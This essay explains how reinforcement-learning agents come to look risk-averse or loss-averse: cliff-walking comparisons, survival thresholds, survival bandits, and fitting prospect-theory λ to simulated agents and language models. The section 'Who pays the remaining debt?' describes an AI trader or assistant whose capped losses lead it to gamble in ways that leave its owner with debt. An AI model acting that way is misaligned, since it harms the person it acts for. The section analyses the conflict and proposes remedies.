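An ε-greedy agent moves at random with probability ε and receives no bonus for it. Whether this makes it careful depends on how it learns. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, as if the agent would make no more random moves. SARSA uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, which may be random:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

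The standard comparison uses a cliff-walking task from Sutton and Barto's textbook. R Documentation's *Cliff_walking* describes the task. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1. Falling gives a reward of -100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the moves themselves are deterministic.

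The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps. Q-learning learns to prefer it because an agent that makes no random moves gets a return of −13. With ε = 0.1, each step beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of being a random move over the edge. Ten such steps lower the expected return by about 25, not counting the walk back from the start after a fall. A route one row higher takes 15 steps, and falling from it requires two random moves towards the cliff close together, so the risk of falling lowers its expected return by less than 1. SARSA's estimates include these losses, so it learns to stay away from the edge. *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* reports this pattern in simulations, where SARSA tended to keep away from the cliff and take more steps.

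SARSA's caution depends on the exploration rate. The expected cost of falling from the edge is about 250·ε, while the higher route costs 2 extra steps, so the edge becomes the better route when ε is below about 0.8%. artint.info's *On-Policy Learning* gives learned values for another small task, in which going up from the start leads to a state where random moves are dangerous:

| Method | Value of going right | Value of going up | Preferred action |
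|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | up |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | up |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | right |

SARSA still maximizes an average return. It learns the return of an agent that sometimes slips, and such an agent does better on average away from the edge. If the coin flip ends the game, no later slip can affect the return, so SARSA and Q-learning both value the flip at 50. An experimenter can remove the caution by lowering ε towards zero while the agent keeps learning. If exploration and learning stopped at the same moment, the agent would keep its old values and continue to take the longer route even though it no longer slipped.

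An agent with an entropy bonus also takes its own randomness into account, but the worse an action is, the less often the agent takes it. At T = 10, an action that is 100 worse than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely, whereas an ε-greedy agent picks every bad action equally often. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) show this in a navigation task, where the agent with the entropy bonus moved precisely near penalised regions and more randomly once it had passed them. When they added constant noise to an ordinary agent, it could get around a new obstacle only by sometimes entering the penalised regions.

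The entropy bonus can still draw the agent away from the cliff, because one of the four moves is unusable at the edge. At T = 1, choosing evenly among four equally good moves earns a bonus of 1.39 per step, while choosing among three earns 1.10. Both exceed the step cost of 1, so without discounting the agent would do best never to reach the goal. It would wander at a safe distance from the cliff, which an observer could easily mistake for an aversion to falling.

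## Can the environment alone make a risk-neutral agent look loss-averse?

An agent that correctly estimates and maximizes its average return can still refuse a gamble with a good average payoff when losing would end the run and forfeit all later rewards. In other environments, the same risk of the run ending makes the agent gamble.

### The coin flip with a survival threshold

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure amount and a coin flip that pays 0 or 100. If it then holds at least 60, it survives and earns another 200. Otherwise, its run ends. With no savings, the agent values the flip at 0.5·(100 + 200) = 150. A sure 59 is worth only 59 because the agent would not survive, so it turns down every sure amount below 60. With savings of 30, a sure 30 is enough to survive and is worth 30 + 200 = 230, so the agent takes it over the flip. With savings of 60 or more, the agent survives either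 way, so the future 200 does not affect its choice.

| Savings | Sure amount at which the agent gives up the flip | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | risk-seeking |
| 30 | 30 | risk-averse |
| 60 or more | 50 | risk-neutral |

*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (2015) describes a similar pattern that biologists call the energy budget rule. A foraging animal should choose a constant food source over a variable one with the same mean if it expects to have enough energy to survive the night, and the variable one if it expects to fall short. The rule assumes that the animal maximizes its chance of survival, whereas the agent above maximizes reward, and survival matters to it only because it leads to more reward.

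### Safe when growing, bold when declining

Yujiao Chen's *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* studies an agent that faces this kind of choice repeatedly. The state S is a number, like a bank balance, and the reward at each step is the change in S. If S falls to zero or below, the run ends in a catastrophe with a fixed value, usually a penalty.

In the main example of a growing environment, the safe action adds 1 to S. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for a mean of 5.1. The discount factor γ is 0.95 and the catastrophe is worth −100. The optimal agent plays safe in the 30 states nearest catastrophe, where a single loss would cause catastrophe, although immediate rewards alone would favour gambling in every state.

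Without the catastrophe, gambling forever would be worth 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102. Even if a win led straight to a state worth 102, gambling in the danger zone would be worth at most 0.65·(24 + 0.95·102) − 0.35·(30 + 0.95·100), or about 35. Climbing out one safe step at a time delays the growth without risking it.

In a declining environment, both actions lose on average. In Chen's example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for a mean of −18. The catastrophe is worth −100,000. The optimal agent gambles in the 16 states nearest catastrophe and plays safe further away. In those 16 states, the safe action makes catastrophe certain on the next step, so its value is −16 − 0.95·100,000 = −95,016. A winning gamble postpones the catastrophe, so the penalty is discounted more. By direct calculation, gambling from a state of 14 is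 worth about −86,800.

Chen found this reversal across 495 combinations of parameters, and the agent gambled when it was nearest catastrophe in all 69 declining environments tested. The reversal resembles prospect theory's caution about gains and boldness about losses, but the agent has no curved utility function and doesn't distort probabilities. The resemblance is only partial, because the value of a state follows an S-shaped curve as S rises in growing environments but a staircase in declining ones.

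The gambling also depends on a severe penalty. If the catastrophe were worth 0, the agent would take the safe step into it, because losing 16 and then nothing more is better than a gamble that loses 18 on average and may lead to further losses. Similarly, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) models death as a state of zero reward and reports that idealized learning agents avoid it if their other rewards are positive and seek it if those rewards are negative.

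### Where the ratio of 2.23 comes from

Chen measures the effect of the catastrophe by comparing how much value the agent loses after a loss of size L with how much it gains after a win of size G:

value ratio = [ V(S) − V(S − L) ] / [ V(S + G) − V(S) ]

V(S) is the value of state S under the best policy. In growing environments, the ratio peaks near the edge of the danger zone and approaches a constant far from it.

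Far from catastrophe, the agent always gambles. Its value falls slightly short of 102 because a run of losses could still ruin it. Call this shortfall u(S). Subtracting the Bellman equation for V(S) from the equation without a catastrophe cancels the rewards and leaves

u(S) = γ · [ p·u(S + G) + (1 − p)·u(S − L) ]

where p is the probability of winning. At large S, each win multiplies the shortfall by a constant factor z between 0 and 1, and each loss multiplies it by z^(−L/G). Substituting these into the equation gives z, and z gives the ratio:

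γ · [ p·z + (1 − p)·z^(−L/G) ] = 1

far-field ratio = ( z^(−L/G) − 1 ) / ( 1 − z )

With p = 0.65, γ = 0.95 and losses 1.25 times as large as wins, z is 0.600. A win removes 40.0% of the shortfall and a loss adds 89.3%, so the ratio is 0.893/0.400, or 2.23. When wins and losses are the same size, z is 0.467 and the ratio simplifies to 1/z, or 2.14, so most of the asymmetry remains. In all 48 combinations of p, γ and L/G that Chen compared, the catastrophe contributed more than the unequal payoffs.

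These figures are close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 only because of the parameters chosen. With equal payoffs and the same γ, the ratio is 1.55 at p = 0.55 and 4.34 at p = 0.80. Doubling both payoffs or changing the catastrophe's penalty does not affect the ratio. The formula matched the ratios Chen computed for 343 growing environments, with a median error of 0.14%.

Chen also tested whether an agent could learn this behaviour without knowing the odds. A Q-learning agent trained for 500,000 episodes learned state values that correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in the growing example and 1.00 in the declining one. Correlation does not detect errors in the overall level or scale of the values, but the agent also learned where to play safe and where to gamble. Chen also added random noise to the transitions, with a standard deviation of up to half the size of a loss. Noise in the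 safe action changed the far-field ratio by at most 0.41%, and noise in the risky action lowered it by up to 9.6%.

### A ratio of 2.23 without loss-averse choices

Chen warns that the ratio compares slopes of the value function and does not estimate the psychological λ. For example, when the agent is so far from catastrophe that its shortfall is 0.1, a loss reduces its immediate reward by 30 and its future value by about 0.09, while a win adds 24 and about 0.04. The changes in future value have a ratio of 2.23, but they are too small to influence the choice, so a loss-aversion model fitted to the agent's choices there would give a λ close to 1.

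In the danger zone, the agent refuses gambles with a positive mean, so a fit to its choices would give a λ above 1. The environment can therefore make a risk-neutral agent look loss-averse, but only where a loss threatens its survival. Without a catastrophe, every state would be worth 102, and the value ratio would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

### When the agent cannot lose more than it has

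Chen's agent bears its losses in full, even when they ruin it. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that do not bear all of their losses. They build on the survival bandit, which Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) analyse in *The Survival Bandit Problem*. A bandit is a repeated choice among options with random payoffs. In the survival version, payoffs add to or subtract from a budget, and the run ends when the budget is gone. The agents that Riou and colleagues study have to learn the odds as they play, and no learning rule has the lowest risk of ruin in every such game.

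Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent knows the odds. With a budget b, it maximizes

value = average of max(−b, R) + average future value over the outcomes it survives

where R is the payoff. The first term caps losses at b and so favours gambling. The second favours caution, because only a surviving agent earns anything later.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. The user leaves when it runs out. With one round left and a budget of 10, the options compare as follows:

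| Response | Possible payoffs | Uncapped mean | Mean with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the very detailed answer, since a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. With many rounds left, it has more to lose by driving the user away. If survival were worth the same at every budget, asking for detail would beat the very detailed answer once survival was worth more than 160. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the very detailed answer disappeared between horizons of 100 and 200 rounds. The assistant then asked for more detail at low budgets and gave the moderate answer, which has the best mean, at higher ones.

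They prove sufficient conditions for each of these patterns. An agent with a small budget gambles when little time remains and is cautious when a lot remains. The agent is risk-neutral once its budget is large enough. For example, ten rounds with a maximum loss of 100 per round cannot exhaust a budget above 1,000. Their terms differ slightly from the usual ones. "Risk-seeking" means choosing an action for its good outcomes while ignoring how bad the others are, and the cautious agent picks the action most likely to let it keep playing.

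### Who pays the remaining debt?

The cap on losses can create a conflict of interest between the agent and the person it acts for. An AI trader stops receiving rewards when a company fails, but the owner may still owe the company's debts.

One of their games shows how costly this can be. An agent with $1 plays three rounds, each time choosing between a sure $1 and a coin flip for +$10 or −$10. The agent's best plan is to flip first and, if it wins, flip again. It then takes the sure dollar if it has $21, or flips again if it has $1. By direct calculation, this plan leaves the agent with $6.88 on average, compared with $4 from taking the sure dollar every time. But the plan ends in a $9 debt in 62.5% of runs, and a person who has to pay that debt averages only $1.25.

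Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models. In the three-round game, three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flip when told to compute for as long as they needed, and the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose the sure dollar. All five chose the sure dollar in the ten-round game. The researchers present these results as illustrations, not statistical evidence. Gemini's ten-round calculation left out the cap on losses, so its choice does not show that it was balancing the cap against survival.

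Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome does not fix the problem. At a budget of 10, changing the assistant's worst payoff from −100 to −10,000 makes no difference. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead propose rewarding outcomes that a safer action can produce and the risky action cannot. With one round left, adding more than 8 to the payoff for a neutral user makes asking for detail the best choice.

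They prove that this is possible when two actions have no outcomes in common. The assistant could still be steered in this way if it could not ask for detail, although they suggest otherwise. Only the moderate answer can leave the user dissatisfied, so a small positive reward for that outcome would make the moderate answer worth more than 9, though it would be a strange outcome to reward.

Another remedy is for the agent to plan further ahead, so that it loses more if it is ruined. The less the safer action improves survival, the longer the horizon has to be. Planning over more rounds also takes more computation, and it can make a reckless agent too cautious. For example, an assistant with a low budget and a long horizon keeps asking for detail, although the moderate answer has a mean seven times as high.

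### Caution that fades with distance

An asymmetric learner is equally cautious about the coin flip whether its savings are 0 or 1,000, but when an agent is cautious because it might fail, its caution depends on how close it is to failure.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, work out this dependence for an investor who stakes a fixed fraction of wealth on repeated bets and must stop if wealth falls to a threshold. The investor maximizes the average logarithm of final wealth, so is somewhat risk-averse even without the threshold. With a 55% chance of winning an even bet, the best stake is exactly 10% of wealth if wealth can never fall to the threshold. If it can, the best long-run stake is about 6.8% for an investor who starts with 2.7 times the threshold, and 8.3% for one who starts with 7.4 times.

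An analyst who left out the threshold would attribute the smaller stakes to a more curved utility function. On the usual scale, where logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1, direct calculation gives apparent coefficients of 1.46 and 1.20 for the two investors, even though they have the same objective. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also found stakes above 10% when an investor could fall well past the threshold but still keep nearly the threshold amount, because the cap on losses made gambling attractive, as it did in the survival bandit.

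If survival is the goal itself, an agent's caution need not fade as its fortune grows. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (Guilmant, Luca and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who cares only about avoiding ruin. With a fortune of 1, this investor prefers a bet with a mean gain of 0.5 to one with a mean gain of 4.5. The first wins 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise loses 1, so repeating it leads to eventual ruin a third of the time. The second wins 10 or loses 1 with equal probability, so it causes immediate ruin half the time. In some of these games, the best strategy keeps using an action with a lower mean at arbitrarily large fortunes.

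A change in attitude to risk as wealth grows does not show that failure is the cause, either. The agent with compressed values also becomes less cautious about the coin flip when a sure reward follows, although nothing in that task can end its run. If an experimenter removed every failure state, a risk-neutral agent would stop being cautious once it had learned the new environment's values, but the agent with compressed values would stay cautious because its caution comes from the compression.

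## Which of these mechanisms can a fitted loss-aversion model tell apart?

An experimenter can recognise some of the mechanisms behind risk taking by fitting the loss-aversion model to an agent's choices between 50/50 mixed gambles and a sure 0. Other mechanisms produce exactly the same choices as a built-in loss weight, so the fit cannot distinguish them from one, however many gambles the agent answers.

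### An exact tie

Consider three agents that accept an even chance of a gain G or a loss L when G exceeds 2L. One has linear value and weighs losses double. One maximizes CVaR at α = 0.75. The third learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, and has tried each gamble often enough for its estimates to settle. Direct calculation gives these values:

| Agent | Value of the gamble | Value of +25 or −10 |
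|---|---|---|
| Loss weight λ = 2 | (G − 2L)/2 | 2.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | (G − 2L)/3 | 1.67 |
| Two-to-one learner | (G − 2L)/3 | 1.67 |

The CVaR agent and the learner value every gamble at two thirds of what the loss-weighting agent does. A softmax rule multiplies value by β, so a higher β makes up the difference. At β = 0.4, the loss-weighting agent accepts the gamble of +25 or −10 with probability 0.73. The other two accept it with the same probability at β = 0.6, and the match holds for every G and L. The three agents therefore have the same preferences and make mistakes equally often, and a fit to any of them gives λ = 2. A million choices would give a very precise estimate of λ but would not show which agent made them.

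Any λ above 1 matches both a learner whose two learning rates differ by a factor of λ and a CVaR agent with α = 0.5 + 0.5/λ. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 corresponds to α ≈ 0.72.

A fourth tied agent comes from economics. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) uses Gul's 1991 model, in which people dislike outcomes that disappoint them. For two equally likely payoffs, the better one gets a weight of 1/(2 + b) and the worse one gets the rest, where b measures disappointment aversion. With b = 1 and linear utility, a mixed gamble is again worth (G − 2L)/3.

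A gamble without losses distinguishes the loss-weighting agent from the CVaR agent and the learner. The loss-weighting agent values a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 50, while the other two value it at 33.3 because they give the worse payoff of any 50/50 gamble two thirds of the weight. Distinguishing the CVaR agent from the learner also requires gambles with unequal odds.

### The other mechanisms on the same gambles

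An agent with exponential utility accepts when e^(−kG) + e^(kL) is below 2. At k = 0.0481, it matches λ = 2 at a possible loss of 10 and nowhere else:

| Possible loss | Gain needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 14 | about 68 | 4.8 |
| 15 | no gain is enough | none |

An experimenter who varied only the gain would mistake this agent for a loss-averse one. Varying the loss would reveal the mistake, because no single λ fits all the rows. The agent from the work on control as inference, which acts as if it could choose chance outcomes, shows the opposite pattern. At T = 50, its apparent λ falls from 0.83 for a possible loss of 10 to 0.31 for a loss of 100.

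Pohlen and colleagues' value rescaling compresses gains and losses equally, so an agent trained with it accepts a gamble whenever G exceeds L. The fit therefore gives λ = 1, and only the curvature ρ can represent the compression. It does so approximately, because the ρ that matches the agent's value for a coin flip rises from 0.60 for a prize of 100 to 0.73 for a prize of 10,000.

If an agent clips rewards to between −1 and 1, and every amount on offer is at least 1, it values every mixed gamble at 0, the same as refusing. If it breaks ties at random, the fitted β goes to zero, and every λ then predicts 50% acceptance. The software may still print a λ, but it will be the ratio of two slopes that are both noise. If the agent breaks ties by refusing, it rejects every gamble, and any λ well above the largest gain-to-loss ratio in the set fits perfectly.

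For an agent trained with an entropy bonus, the fit gives λ = 1, and β fully absorbs the temperature. If the menu has more buttons for one choice than the other, the regression also needs an intercept to capture a general tendency to accept or refuse. With three buttons for refusing and one for accepting, this regression gives λ = 1 and an intercept of −1.10.

In a dangerous environment, the apparent λ depends on the agent's savings, which the model usually leaves out. Suppose the agent earns another 200 if it ends the choice with at least 60, and is offered a gamble with even odds of winning or losing. With savings of 65, losing 10 would take it below 60 and forfeit the 200, so it needs a possible gain of 210 to risk that loss, and its apparent λ is 21. With savings of 100, it accepts any gain above 10, and its apparent λ is 1. Fitting a single λ to choices from both situations would give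 a value that describes neither.

Estimation errors matter here only when the agent learns about the gambles by trying them. If the experimenter states the odds and the agent uses them, it has no estimate to get wrong.

### Loss aversion without λ

The fitted model can represent loss aversion in more than one way. *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011) tested a fitting method on simulated and real choices, and found that prospect theory can produce loss aversion without the loss-aversion parameter λ unless researchers constrain the parameters.

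Separate exponents for gains and losses can make an agent's choices look loss-averse even when λ is 1. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 1 for losses, and amounts are in dollars. The agent then needs a gain of $32 to risk losing $16, and a gain of $243 to risk losing $81. If the analyst enters the same choices in cents, λ falls from 1 to 0.40. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, give gains and losses the same exponent for this reason.

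Probability weighting can do the same job. Pachur and Kellen (2013), in *Modeling Gain-Loss Asymmetries in Risky Choice*, fitted ten versions of prospect theory to choices that about 60 people had made in 138 problems. The standard version gave a median λ of 1.40, with 72% of participants above 1, and it fitted better than a version with no gain-loss asymmetry. But the best version of all had no λ. It used the same value function for gains and losses, and gave more weight to the probability of a loss than to the same probability of a gain. Its weighting function is

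w(p) = δ·p^γ / (δ·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

with a separate δ for gains and losses. A higher δ raises the whole curve.

Direct calculation shows that with linear value, γ = 1, δ = 0.5 for gains and δ = 2 for losses, this version gives every two-outcome gamble the same value as the two-to-one asymmetric learner does, at any odds. Fitting the standard model to this learner's choices on 50/50 mixed gambles would therefore give λ = 2, while fitting Pachur and Kellen's best version would give λ = 1. A report of "no loss aversion" is thus uninformative without the rest of the fitted model. The match doesn't imply that Pachur and Kellen's participants were asymmetric learners, since they read the odds and had nothing to learn.

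Pachur et al. (2018), in *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, directed human participants' attention towards losses or gains and found systematic differences in the fitted λ. They take this as evidence that an as-if model can reflect how people process information. The way a person divides attention between gains and losses is therefore another possible cause of a high λ.

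### How precisely can a fit recover λ?

Even if an agent follows the loss-aversion model, noise in its choices can make the fitted λ wrong. Researchers check for this with a parameter recovery study, in which they simulate choices from known parameter values, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the known values.

Walasek and Stewart simulated choices on 100 mixed gambles, combining gains and losses from $2 to $20, with thousands of different parameter settings, then fitted the model to those choices. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. The main cause was a trade-off between λ and the intercept. A strong general tendency to refuse and a high λ both lead to refusals, so the fit can overestimate one and underestimate the other.

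In their set of 100 gambles, a constant added to the acceptance threshold can offset a lower λ almost completely. Suppose one agent accepts when G exceeds 2L and another when G exceeds 1.5L + 3. Direct calculation shows that whenever one agent strictly prefers to accept or reject a gamble, the other shares that preference or is indifferent. Only the pattern of ties and errors could therefore separate a λ of 2 from a λ of 1.5.

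The fits did very accurately recover the overall share of gambles that an agent accepts. Walasek and Stewart suggest simply counting acceptances. The count is a sound measure of how willing an agent is to gamble on a particular set, but it doesn't explain that willingness.

But their title is too pessimistic for artificial agents. In a second simulation, with a true λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 choices and 0.07 after 640. This spread was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, as expected from sampling noise. Few people would answer 6,400 gambles, but a simulated agent can do so in seconds, which should reduce the spread to about 0.02. More choices therefore solve the problem of noisy estimates, but they don't break the exact tie.

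Statistical pooling helps in a similar way. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports more reliable individual estimates from hierarchical methods, which use the whole group's choices to stabilise each person's fit. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* also lets the amount of noise differ between gambles with only gains, only losses and both. This helps because λ multiplies both options in a choice between two losses, as β does. If a model has a single β for all gambles, the fitted λ can be lower for an agent that is merely less consistent about losses.

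### The range of gambles on offer

The choice of gambles can move λ as much as the differences between people do. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, randomly assigned 358 online participants to four sets of 64 gambles. In each set, the gains ran either from $6 to $20 in steps of $2 or from $12 to $40 in steps of $4, and so did the losses. Walasek and Stewart then repeated the experiment with 423 new participants. The median λ was:

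| Largest gain | Largest loss | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| $40 | $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| $40 | $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

With gains up to $60 and losses up to $20, the median λ rose to 2.28. Studies in this field usually offer gains up to twice as large as the losses, so part of the standard human λ of about 2 might come from the range of gambles offered.

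The researchers had predicted the pattern from a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. When losses range up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss and a $20 gain are each halfway up their range, so they are judged equal in size, which implies a λ of 2.

André and de Langhe objected in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* that each condition's λ came from different gambles. When they used only the gambles that all conditions shared, λ no longer differed. In their reply, Walasek and colleagues agree that comparing λ across different sets was a mistake. But they point out that people accepted the shared gambles at very different rates depending on the other gambles in the set, so the context did change behaviour. It is unclear whether the context changed the weight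 on losses or a general willingness to gamble, because λ and the intercept trade off against each other.

They also found that the λ fitted to a random half of a person's choices barely predicts the λ fitted to the other half. Simulated noise alone produced much smaller differences between halves. They argue that prospect theory is slightly wrong about how people choose, and that this error biases λ differently for each set of gambles.

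An artificial agent can show the same effect without being sensitive to context. The exponential-utility agent has fixed preferences, but a fit would give a λ below 1.4 if all losses were under 5 and a much higher one if they were between 10 and 14. A λ that changes with the range is therefore a sign that the model is wrong or that the agent's values depend on context. A stable λ is less informative, since the tied agents keep a λ of 2 in every range.

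### When the missing mechanism is in the learning

There are more ways to misread a risk attitude in tasks where the agent learns the odds. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed data from 792 people and found risk aversion in behaviour that had looked like habit and slow learning. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. The average BIC was 368.8 with risk sensitivity and 371.5 without it. Although these averages are close, the risk-sensitive model fitted many people much better, often with α below 0.2.

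A simulation shows how risk sensitivity can be mistaken for slow learning or habit. The agent has to pick option A for six trials and may then switch to B. A stops giving rewards after trial 7. An agent that chooses by the mean switches on trial 10. Agents with α of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switch on trials 11, 12 and 13, respectively, and a model without risk sensitivity can fit this delay only with slow learning or habit.

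When Gagne and Dayan simulated choices from the fitted risk-sensitive model and refitted it, the true and recovered values of α had a rank correlation of 0.71. That is high enough to rank people roughly by caution, but too low to rely on one person's α. In this model, α also combines dislike of risk with dislike of unfamiliar odds. The task could not separate the fixed-level, precommitted and nested forms of CVaR, which gave equivalent results for these people.

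Learning rates are just as easy to misread. In *Bias or Optimality*, Godara (2025) simulated an ideal Bayesian learner that chooses between two options, each paying 1 or 0, and sees both results every time. After a successes and b failures, the learner's estimate of an option is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). This is the ordinary learning rule with equal rates for good and bad surprises, except that the rate falls with each result. The first result moves the estimate a third of the way towards the outcome, the second a quarter, and the twenty-fourth only 1/26.

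Godara then fitted the standard model, in which the learning rates differ for good and bad surprises but stay constant over time. The fitted rates showed a positivity bias, meaning a higher rate for good surprises about the chosen option, and the reverse for the unchosen one. Together these make up a confirmation bias, but the Bayesian learner that produced the data had neither. It switches options less and less because late results hardly change its estimates. A model with constant rates can reproduce this pattern with higher rates for results that favour the current choice, which keep the two options' values apart.

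An analyst who fitted a two-to-one ratio of learning rates in favour of good surprises and read it as a risk attitude would calculate from the expectile formula that the learner values the coin flip at 66.7, although the Bayesian learner's own estimate approaches 50. Louie's simulated agents also had a single learning rate but looked asymmetric for an unrelated reason, so unequal fitted rates are weak evidence of unequal learning.

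Godara also refitted human choices from an earlier experiment. The Bayesian model had the lowest average BIC, at 22.1, against 23.3 for a model with confirmation bias and 24.6 for one with equal, constant rates. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and without the penalty for extra parameters the biased models fitted better. Godara doesn't conclude that people are Bayesian, but suggests a test to tell the models apart. When both options give a reward half the time, the Bayesian estimates end up near 0.5, while confirmation bias pushes them apart. The experimenter could train people separately on a new option whose reward rate lies between the two models' estimates of an old one, then ask them to choose between the new and the old.

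### Fits to language models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) applied the standard method to nine language models. Each model played 30 simulated participants, who each made 90 choices between a stated 50/50 gamble and a sure amount. A third of the gambles were mixed, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. The fitted λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the usual human figure of about 2.

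The estimates at both ends of this range are unreliable. The highest, 1.59, is for Llama 4 Maverick, but a constant acceptance rate would have predicted its choices better than any money-based model did. The lowest, 0.88, is for GPT-4o mini, which gambled on 54% of the trials where gambling had the lower average payoff. The estimates for the other seven language models lie between 1.03 and 1.19.

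The fit also used separate exponents for gains and losses, so its λ depends on the unit of money. By direct calculation, expressing the same choices in pence would raise Llama 4 Maverick's λ to about 2.95 and GPT-4o mini's to about 1.05. All nine models would then have a λ above 1. λ would change little for most of the other models, because their two exponents are nearly equal.

Some models chose too consistently for the fit to measure their loss aversion. In a version about stock trading, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 took the option with the higher average payoff almost every time. In three of the six sets of choices, they also refused all 184 gambles whose gain equalled the loss. The fit returned λ = 1.11 with a narrow interval, but any λ slightly above 1 reproduces these choices, and so does a rule of refusing gambles when the average payoffs are equal. The researchers sensibly decline to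 interpret this estimate.

The way the gambles were presented also affected λ. In the abstract gambling task, with a shared exponent, Kimi K2.5 had a λ of 1.07 when it saw each gamble alone, 1.18 when it could see its earlier answers, and 1.28 when it answered the whole list at once. A fixed loss weight inside the model would not by itself explain these differences.

The low values rule out strong loss aversion and strong versions of the tied mechanisms, but not weak versions of either. A CVaR agent is cautious about both gains and losses, so to match it on gambles without mixed outcomes, the fitted model needs a lower exponent for gains than for losses. At α = 0.75, direct calculation gives exponents of 0.63 for gains and 1.71 for losses. For a mild CVaR agent with an apparent λ of 1.04, the exponents differ by only about 0.06. When GPT-5 nano could see its earlier answers, it also had a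 λ of 1.04, and its exponent for gains was 0.08 lower than its exponent for losses. This rough comparison does not favour a small loss weight over a small aversion to bad outcomes in general.

The study also shows how pooling participants can make a model comparison misleading. One of its choice models used each simulated participant's own ratings of how outcomes would feel. When Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier answers, this model beat prospect theory fitted to all participants together by 408 BIC points, but lost to prospect theory fitted to each participant separately, with a BIC of 985 against 819. The ratings may have helped only because they varied between participants, as the participants' preferences did.

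A language model can also do the fitting. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to 125 past choices by a simulated customer and asked it to choose on the customer's behalf. The customer divided a budget between two assets, each of which paid out in one of two equally likely situations. GPT-5 learned ordinary risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. Gemini did best with highly disappointment-averse customers, and Claude learned across the widest range of customers.

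The choices contained the information GPT-5 missed. Direct calculation shows that a customer with linear utility and b = 1 buys equal amounts of both assets unless one costs more than twice as much as the other. A customer with a curved utility function and no disappointment aversion buys more of the cheaper asset whenever the prices differ.

### What each mechanism looks like in a fit

These entries are direct calculations for 50/50 mixed gambles against a sure 0, and assume that the agent has settled values unless the row concerns estimation:

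| Mechanism | Apparent λ | Parameter that absorbs it | Design that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight of 2 | 2 | λ | Gambles without losses, which it values at their mean |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 2 | λ, or probability weighting | Gambles without losses, at several odds |
| Two-to-one learning | 2 | λ, or probability weighting | Gambles without losses, at several odds |
| Exponential utility, k = 0.0481 | 1.05 at a loss of 1, 2 at a loss of 10 | λ, with a poor fit | Losses of different sizes |
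| Control as inference, T = 50 | 0.83 at a loss of 10, 0.31 at a loss of 100 | λ below 1 | Losses of different sizes |
| Value rescaling | 1 | Curvature ρ | Gambles without losses, at several stakes |
| Rewards clipped at 1 | Undetermined | β, which falls to zero | Amounts below 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 1 | β | The same gambles at another temperature |
| Three buttons for refusing, T = 10 | 3.2 at a loss of 10, 1.2 at a loss of 100 | Intercept | One button for each response |
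| Survival threshold of 60 | 21 with savings of 65, 1 with savings of 100 (loss of 10) | λ | Different savings |
| Estimation errors | No effect with stated odds | Learning rate or habit, in learned tasks | Forced trials of every option |

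## Where do agents that make the same choices part ways?

One agent weighs losses double, another maximizes CVaR at α = 0.75, and a third learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones. All three accept an even chance of gaining G or losing L exactly when G exceeds 2L. Their choices match only on gambles of this kind and diverge when the payoffs, odds or number of plays change. The most cautious agent in one comparison can be bolder than another in the next. The figures for these agents are direct calculations, with zero as the loss-weighting agent's reference point.

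### Different odds

On a coin flip for 100, which contains no loss, the loss-weighting agent is risk-neutral, while the other two value the flip at 33.3. Those two agree only because the odds are even:
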